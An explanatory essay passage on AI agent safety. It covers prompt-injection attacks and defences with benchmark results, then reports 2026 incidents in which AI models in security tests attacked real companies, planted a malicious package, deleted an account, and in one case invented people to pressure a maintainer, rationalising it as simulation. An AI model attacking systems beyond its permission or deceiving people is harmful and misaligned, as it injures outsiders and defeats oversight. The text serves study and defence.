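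Two simple methods did best. One asked for help when the agent gave no action a high probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that took longer was more likely to get help. Asking at random worked because running past the coin does no harm in this game and leaves time to ask. It would be much less useful if the first wrong action caused the harm. Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

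Language models have more usable information about their own uncertainty. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, chat models were poorly calibrated, but their right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than their wrong ones, especially in more capable models. A developer could therefore use real cases to choose a probability below which the model asks for help.

Another experiment gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools. Adding an instruction to quit whenever they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The instruction is easy to add, but the experiment did not test a general reminder to be careful, which might have worked as well, and it relied on another language model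 for the scoring.

Asking for help has practical limits. One person can supervise only so many agents, and a model could evade supervision by not asking. Plaut replies that the method is meant for training, where it should make an agent unsure of its objective and so give it a reason to ask, and not for catching agents that are already hiding something.

Plaut and collaborators also proved that an agent can become nearly as good as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes can't be undone. For example, if the number of requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one applies to similar ones.

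A second theorem covers an agent that has no mentor and can either act or choose a safe default. It assumes that the reward for acting does not fall too suddenly as situations become less familiar, which is again a limit on a Lipschitz constant. Suppose acting earns a reward of 1 in a fully familiar situation. If the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance from that situation, it cannot be negative within a distance of 1. If it can fall by up to 10 per unit, this guarantee holds only within a distance of 0.1.

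The results of Slutzky and colleagues give reason to expect such sharp changes where safety is concerned. Two servers may run the same software and differ only in that one is not on the client's list of machines the agent may test. A detector that measures overall similarity would register almost no difference between them.

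## 2022–2026: agents facing inputs chosen by an attacker

An agent that investigates a break-in has to read logs, scripts and messages that the intruder may have written. The intruder can look for an input that makes the agent fail, then reuse it as often as they like.

### Why a good average gives no assurance

Suppose a defence stops 99% of the attacks in a test. An attacker with 200 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

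1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

To keep that probability below 5%, the defence would have to stop about 99.975% of attempts.

A system's average performance in ordinary use is even less informative when an attacker chooses the inputs, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Wording that makes an agent forward private files may appear by chance in one email in ten million, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every email they send.

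### One stream of text

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, a document or an email rather than talking to the agent. This matters little for a chatbot that only summarises the page, but the planted text can make an agent send files or change settings.

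A database can avoid a similar problem by receiving a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing typed into the name field can run as a command. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority. But the same weights process all of the tokens, and nothing in the network prevents a sentence in the web page from affecting the next action. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the lack of a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

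The model has therefore only learned the distinction, and may have learned it badly. Willison (2026) describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge where a passage came from partly by its style. When the researchers changed the style of attack passages but kept their meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style probably matches the source in most training examples, which would make it a shortcut, like using grass to recognize cows.

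### Defences before and after the attacker adapts

AgentDojo was the standard early test. It simulates office software, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. A program checks the simulated accounts to see whose goal the agent carried out. With the most effective attack wording, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. One defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside data, and removed the rest. This lowered the rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of cases the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

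Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one attack, and made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add new attacks. Many later studies still reported results on the original ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them.

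The table shows some of the results on 80 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attacker was a program that could query the defended system up to 800 times per case and use the responses to improve its next try. The fourth column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the program never succeeded.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
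|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini, marking text by its source | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini, repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Gemini, a separate detector (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Gemini, comparing two runs (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection (Meta SecAlign) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
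| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

GPT-5 Mini would rate as perfectly safe on a fixed test, but the adaptive attacker beat it in three cases out of four. PIGuard made attacks harder, but it blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The attacking program had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as access to a detector's confidence score, but inside information was not always necessary. On a Llama model, its attacks on the MELON defence succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with the details. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

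Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures partly to distribution shift. A developer who trains a defence on known attacks relies on new ones resembling them, but "real attacks will inevitably be out of distribution". *AgentDyn* (2026) supports this. Meta SecAlign followed 1.9% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo and more than four times that share in *AgentDyn*'s new settings, even though no attacker had adapted to it. The new attacks were also designed to be harder, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the increase.

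### Rates in 2026, by number of attempts

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with planted text. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply concealed this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

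Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of weaknesses. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The competition favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted it to take. But a success rate averaged over hundreds of people of mixed skill probably understates what an expert can do.

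Some developers now report how the risk grows with repeated attempts. The figures below are Anthropic's published results, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). We calculated the last column from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
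|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

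The measured rates are lower than the calculation for independent tries predicts because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of all scenarios and succeed on 2% of tries in the rest. The average is 1%, as in the opening example, but at least one of 200 tries succeeds in only 49% of scenarios instead of 87%. The calculation overstates the risk for a typical scenario and understates it for the weak ones, which an attacker will look for. An attacker who learns from each failed try can also succeed more often than one whose tries are independent.

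How well an agent resists attack depends on its setting as well as its model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Willison describes another trial in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, and none obtained its secret. He notes that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated approach would fail.

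Several newer models have attack success rates close to zero in tests. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. An outside company hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts to attack Anthropic's coding agent in 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three current models. If we treat each scenario as one trial, zero failures in 72 is still compatible with the agent being vulnerable in about 4% of similar scenarios.

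Progress has also been less even than the best scores suggest. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks through the chat but higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content.

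### Can anyone secure such an agent?

Gary Marcus and the security researcher Nathan Hamiel argued in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (2025) that even a thousand patches would not be enough to secure coding agents, because the same attack has too many variations. They thought the best defence was not to use the agents. For people who use them anyway, Hamiel recommended keeping language models out of high-risk work, restricting what they can access, and inspecting their inputs and outputs.

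In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." After seeing the Opus 5 results in July 2026, Schneier still held that prevention is impossible in the general case but thought developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim concerned a different attack, and that an architecture that does not mix all its tokens in one stream might escape the problem. That seems right. The evidence shows that nobody has secured current models by training alone, but it does not prove that doing so is impossible.

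Developers answer that an attacker has to get through several layers of defense. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes training the model, adding classifiers that look for attacks, and limiting the agent's access. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% when improved safeguards were added. Safeguards helped less under sustained attack in the Opus 4.6 test, lowering the attacker's success rate with 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

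Without an automated safeguard, a tired person often ends up clicking "approve" on an agent's commands. Anthropic secretly inserted a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic's classifier would have blocked 89% of those commands.

These gains are valuable, but whether they are enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and how many agents an attacker can reach. At the Opus 5 rate, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 similar agents could expect to succeed against about 20. Marcus and Hamiel's advice to abstain is excessive for an agent that edits a disposable copy of some code, but much more reasonable for one that holds the passwords to a company's servers.

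### Limiting what the agent can do

Another approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what can happen when it does. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and others, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In an example from AgentDojo, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file.

One model sees only the request and writes a short program: open the file, find the payee and the amount, make the payment. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the bill and returns those two values. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and records where each value came from. If it computes c from a and b, then

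sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b),

so a value keeps the label "untrusted file" however the program transforms it. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a written rule, such as "pay only accounts in the user's address book unless the user approves".

An instruction hidden in the bill cannot make the agent forward the user's email, because the program has no step that does so. It can still make the second model return the wrong account number, which is why the rule on payees is needed. That rule also distinguishes CaMeL from confining an agent to approved tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent with permission to send email can use it to leak secrets unless something also checks where the contents came from.

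CaMeL protects agents well against attacks but prevents them from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own, less rigid design completed 59 and let a small number of attacks through. *AgentSys* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini, also measured a 30% completion rate for CaMeL and found that it used more than twice as many tokens as a competing system. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks that adapt to each defence, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

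Some of this loss may come from small models or from adapting CaMeL's code to new tests. The rest comes from the design, because nobody can write the full program for a request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks" before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because the plan did not depend on the data in most of the chosen scenarios, so their attacks were bound to fail there. The perfect score therefore applies to tasks where the plan does not depend on the data.

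A simpler defense is to remove or limit one of the three abilities an agent needs before an attacker can use it to steal data. The agent must be able to read private data, read untrusted text and send information out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2026, restricts the third by limiting outgoing network requests. A planted instruction may still distort the agent's answer, but the agent has far fewer ways to send a private file to the attacker.

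### What perfect generalisation would fix

Prompt injection is partly an out-of-distribution failure. A model that applied its training to every unfamiliar text as its developers intended would resist most of the attacks in these tests, because the planted goals are plainly not what the user wants, and a careful person who read the whole conversation would ignore them. The falling success rates show that better training reduces the problem. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.5%) than with other tools (4.8%), and suggest that the coding conversations may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

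The same model would still fail when the text does not show who has authority. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle requests from colleagues, and two identical emails arrive on different days. A colleague wrote the first, and a thief using the colleague's account wrote the second. The agent receives the same input both times, so it will act the same way, and one of the two actions will be wrong. Malware that matches a harmless app in every recorded feature poses the same problem for a detector. More training cannot supply the missing fact, but confirming the request through another channel might.

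Current tests contain few cases like this, so their success rates mostly measure the part of the problem that training can reduce. Attackers have reason to exploit the rest as easier attacks stop working. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that worked 80% of the time. According to Willison's account, the agent never followed a planted instruction. It ran harmful code while doing what looked like ordinary work, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have stopped the attack. Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with no passwords and restricted network access, which limits the damage regardless of what the agent has read.

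## 2026: agents trained in simulations reach real systems

Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do, provided the isolation works. Between January and July 2026, four Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet. Nobody had planted text to mislead them. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

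Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The company was studying its own models, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify the output of the models under study. But the assessment reports many experiments, and several of its findings contradict what Anthropic said in July.

### What the four models did

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built all the tests. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

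In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked the real company instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get most of the packages they use. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to access that company's database.

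An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test shut it down on schedule. The model searched for the target, concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to abandon it did not work. It then entered an outside system and read one person's private information, and it tried to give up seven more times.

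In all four cases, the models' skill, but not their restraint, carried over from simulated networks to real ones. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it was doing.

The seven runs do not give a failure rate. Anthropic found the first six by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but it is unclear how many of those runs offered a path to real systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

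### The July account and its revision

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and such exercises normally have realistic targets, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting.

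A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still held that the test's design had contributed, but it also described two alignment failures. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). It also says that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

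Later tests also weakened the encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic replayed the research model's run many times from the point where it had recognised a real company, letting it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further set of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions 68% of the time. But the chances may not be independent if the model keeps following its own earlier reasoning, and it could then have continued for much longer.

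### Could the models tell that the systems were real?

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the secure connections. We would expect both to confuse a model whose training data ended earlier. Every model is used after its training data ends, so a model that takes unfamiliar dates as a sign of simulation could make this mistake anywhere.

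Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, though. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each response from the run in isolation, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It described the responses as simulated after 72% of its actions and didn't address whether they were real after the rest.

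"Belief" here can only mean what a model writes, how it answers questions and how it acts, and for Mythos 5 these did not agree. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown. Across the run, the model was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% against 13%).

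Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of doubt that did not appear in the model's written output. The company treats these hints as weak evidence because the tools for interpreting internal activity can produce wrong explanations.

### Reruns with edited evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcripts and let the models continue from there.

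| Model and change to the evidence | Reruns in which it acted against the outside systems |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no change | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, stronger signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, a plain statement that the server was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, no change | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, a notice from the system forbidding access | 23% |
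| Opus 4.7, a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In 88% of the reruns with stronger signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, compared with about 11% without them, but it went ahead just as often. Only unambiguous proof made it stop, and even then, in 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company's website and users were real, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. This model therefore failed because it didn't habitually check whose system it was attacking, not because it couldn't recognise that the system was real.

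The research model's behaviour depended more on whether it treated the company as real. It stopped every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when the statement said the company was simulated. When its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

A reminder to stay within the listed systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. As the first section described, an agent's own past actions come to make up most of its input. Here, a few of those actions were enough to make the model disregard an explicit instruction in most reruns. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

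Anthropic notes a limitation of these reruns, which is that each starts partway through a run in which the model has already misbehaved, so some of the misconduct may continue what came before. The reruns also used simulated environments, and another Claude model often wrote the systems' responses.

### What training may have taught the models

Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. This would be a case of label shift, since simulations would be far more common in training than in use.

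Suppose 999 of every 1,000 computer networks a model sees in training are simulated, and a certain sign is 100 times as common on real networks as on simulated ones. A model that has learned these frequencies should respond to the sign by estimating a 100 / (100 + 999), or 9%, chance that the network is real. That estimate is correct for the training distribution, but if half of the networks it sees in deployment are real, the correct estimate is 99%.

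But a strong expectation of simulation can explain only the first few mistakes. Two independent signs of that strength would raise the model's estimate to 91%, and three would raise it to 99.9%. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and received hundreds of responses that looked real to other copies of the model, so something else must have kept it from correcting its error.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records and found that in about 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes, or one in 4,000, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was therefore acceptable. In most of these episodes, the model was operating a simulated computer or website, and a flaw in the task had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake, but this reasoning is dangerous in a model that cannot reliably tell when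 it is in a simulation.

One episode in 4,000 could be enough to matter, since the Arizona State study found that a network quickly learned a missing combination from 0.015% of its examples. But those examples all taught the same lesson, while this reasoning became less common as Mythos 5's training progressed, so the rewards apparently did not encourage it. In the tasks where it was most common, its rate late in training was also higher for Opus 5 (0.21%) than for Mythos 5 (0.14%). Opus 5 later behaved better, so the rate does not explain the difference between the two models well. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

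There is better evidence about what the training left out. Anthropic had built some *alignment environments*. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle made an ordinary exercise impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic worried that the environments made the model lazy. It chose the version trained without them.

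Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5's training from a midway point, this time with a broader set of alignment environments. Another language model then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway version, 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen, and 2.8 for the new version. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the environments out. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that more varied safety training carries over better, but Anthropic's scores only measure how the model reasons in simulations, so they do not show that the new version would have left PyPI alone.

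### Replicating the incidents

Anthropic also built a new simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. The company counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
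|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the test, did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than several older models. The improvement was clearer in a set of ordinary programming tasks that also required crossing a boundary, which Mythos 5 tried to do in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

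Biased reasoning does not explain the ranking in the table. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst scores for biased reasoning, worse than Mythos 5, yet it did serious harm about a quarter as often. Part of the difference must be that Mythos 5 was more willing or able to act on a convenient conclusion.

The percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the program that ran the test adjusted each scenario to provoke misconduct. A more serious problem is that the models were right when they said the exercise was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only in runs where they had said the environment was a simulation.

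### Why a simulated test cannot settle the matter

Let a be the chance that a model does harm when it has concluded that its surroundings are simulated, and b the chance when it has concluded that they are real. If it reaches the first conclusion in a share s of test runs, then

harm in the test = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

On real systems, q replaces s, where q is the share of cases in which the model wrongly concludes that the system is simulated. Suppose a is 60%, b is 0 and s is 50%. The harm rate in the test is then 30%, close to the results for the two newest models. The rate on real systems is 0.6% if q is 1%, and 54% if q is 90%. The test result is 30% in both cases, because the test contains no real systems and cannot measure q.

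Making the simulation more convincing would help, but nobody can be sure of removing every clue the model might use. The calculation also assumes that a and b stay the same outside the test. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, in which case the simulated figure is too low. Measuring q directly would mean running a possibly reckless agent on systems whose owners have not agreed to it.

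We also can't infer b from what the models wrote. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had described as real, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in Mythos 5.

### The UK incident and the reports that followed

In July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

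AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so the incident did not result from a connection left open by mistake. The design of the exercise still contributed, because some prompts wrongly implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 behaved this way even in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

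Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) counts 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected, a rate of 21%, far below the 82% in Anthropic's replication. The exercises differed too much for a direct comparison, and the 43 runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The incident also involved open dishonesty, which Anthropic had not found in its own four incidents. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

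On the same day, AISI's own researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

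Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. This sensibly corrects the argument that a simulated test proves little, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated for bad reasons may well give the same reasons elsewhere. However, the misconduct does not show how often that would happen.

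The newer Claude models' better results are disputed for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models improved because of their training or because they recognized they were being tested. Not every company's newest model has improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

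METR, the evaluation organisation that measures time horizons, should provide an independent view of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts and employees for an investigation of at least eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published its findings by early December. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's August risk report. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

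### Four readings of the incidents

The July account attributed the incidents to human error, and none of the four would have happened if the connection had been closed. People also gave one fictional target a real company's name, did not say which systems were off limits, and supplied a command for giving up that did not work. Anthropic's simpler remedies include asking its testing partners to confirm that an exercise can be solved, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection turns out to be open, when the old wording would mislead the model.

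Human error does not explain why models behaved differently under the same error. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of the replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never did. But Opus 5 nearly always went ahead at the research model's decision point, so the comparison does not show that Opus 5 is safe.

Another possible explanation is distribution shift. The models had trained mostly in simulations, and they applied assumptions that were true there to real systems, where they were false. This explanation fits the research model best. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it reached the wrong answer in 75% of replays of that stage. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence, it did not attack the real systems. The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, since copies of it recognised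 most of the evidence, and it does not fit Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real.

One can also argue that the models generalised well from their training, and that the problem was the habit they had learned. Security exercises reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, so a model that kept going on the real internet was doing what had earned it rewards before. If so, better generalisation would make such incidents more likely, and developers would have to change what training rewards. The effect of the alignment environments, which reward stopping, supports this argument. So does Anthropic's finding, in an April review, that more than 10% of its training environments had problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. However, "it's only a simulation" reasoning became less frequent during training, which counts against the narrower claim that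 rewards directly taught that excuse.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. To study the role of reward hacking, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn reward. In a simplified simulation of the incident, this model attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Like the 2025 study in which a model that learned to cheat went on to sabotage code, this experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but it doesn't prove that this happened at OpenAI.

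The last reading is that the models were reckless and pursued the task without giving enough weight to the harm they might do. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Some signs led it to write that its target might be real, but they did not make it any less likely to act. A careful person who thought there was even a 5% chance of attacking a real company would stop and ask. Mythos 5 gave that estimate in one replay, and when asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Recklessness describes this conduct well but does not explain what caused it. A plausible cause is that the models had been rewarded for persistence.

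These readings are compatible, and the mixture probably differs from model to model, but they call for different remedies. Better recognition of real systems would be enough if the models had merely mistaken the real internet for a simulation. The Opus 4.7 incident is strong evidence that more is needed, because that model recognised the real system and attacked it anyway, until a statement about permission stopped it.

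### A call to recall general-purpose agents

In September 2026, Axios reported at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents until the companies fixed the problem. Marcus argued that the incidents were foreseeable, that some might be illegal, and that the American government had done nothing about them.

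One reader replied that OpenAI's model had not "gone rogue" and that the company had used it irresponsibly, which would make the company liable. This objection about blame is compatible with a recall, since manufacturers recall products that are dangerous through their own fault.

A stronger objection comes from Anthropic's assessment, published before Marcus's proposal. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the released products have safeguards that were switched off in the tests. AISI likewise saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Recalling products from customers would not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened in tests run by developers and evaluators. Anthropic favours a coordinated, verifiable agreement among companies to slow development of the most advanced models.

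However, AISI (2026) also warns that the problem matters beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. Impossible tasks, vague statements of permission and long unsupervised runs can all occur in ordinary work, and Anthropic says it does not know how often they do. The case for a recall depends largely on that frequency and on how many of the reported incidents involved agents that customers were using. Readers cannot work out either number from a total that mixes harmless events in test environments with attacks on real companies.
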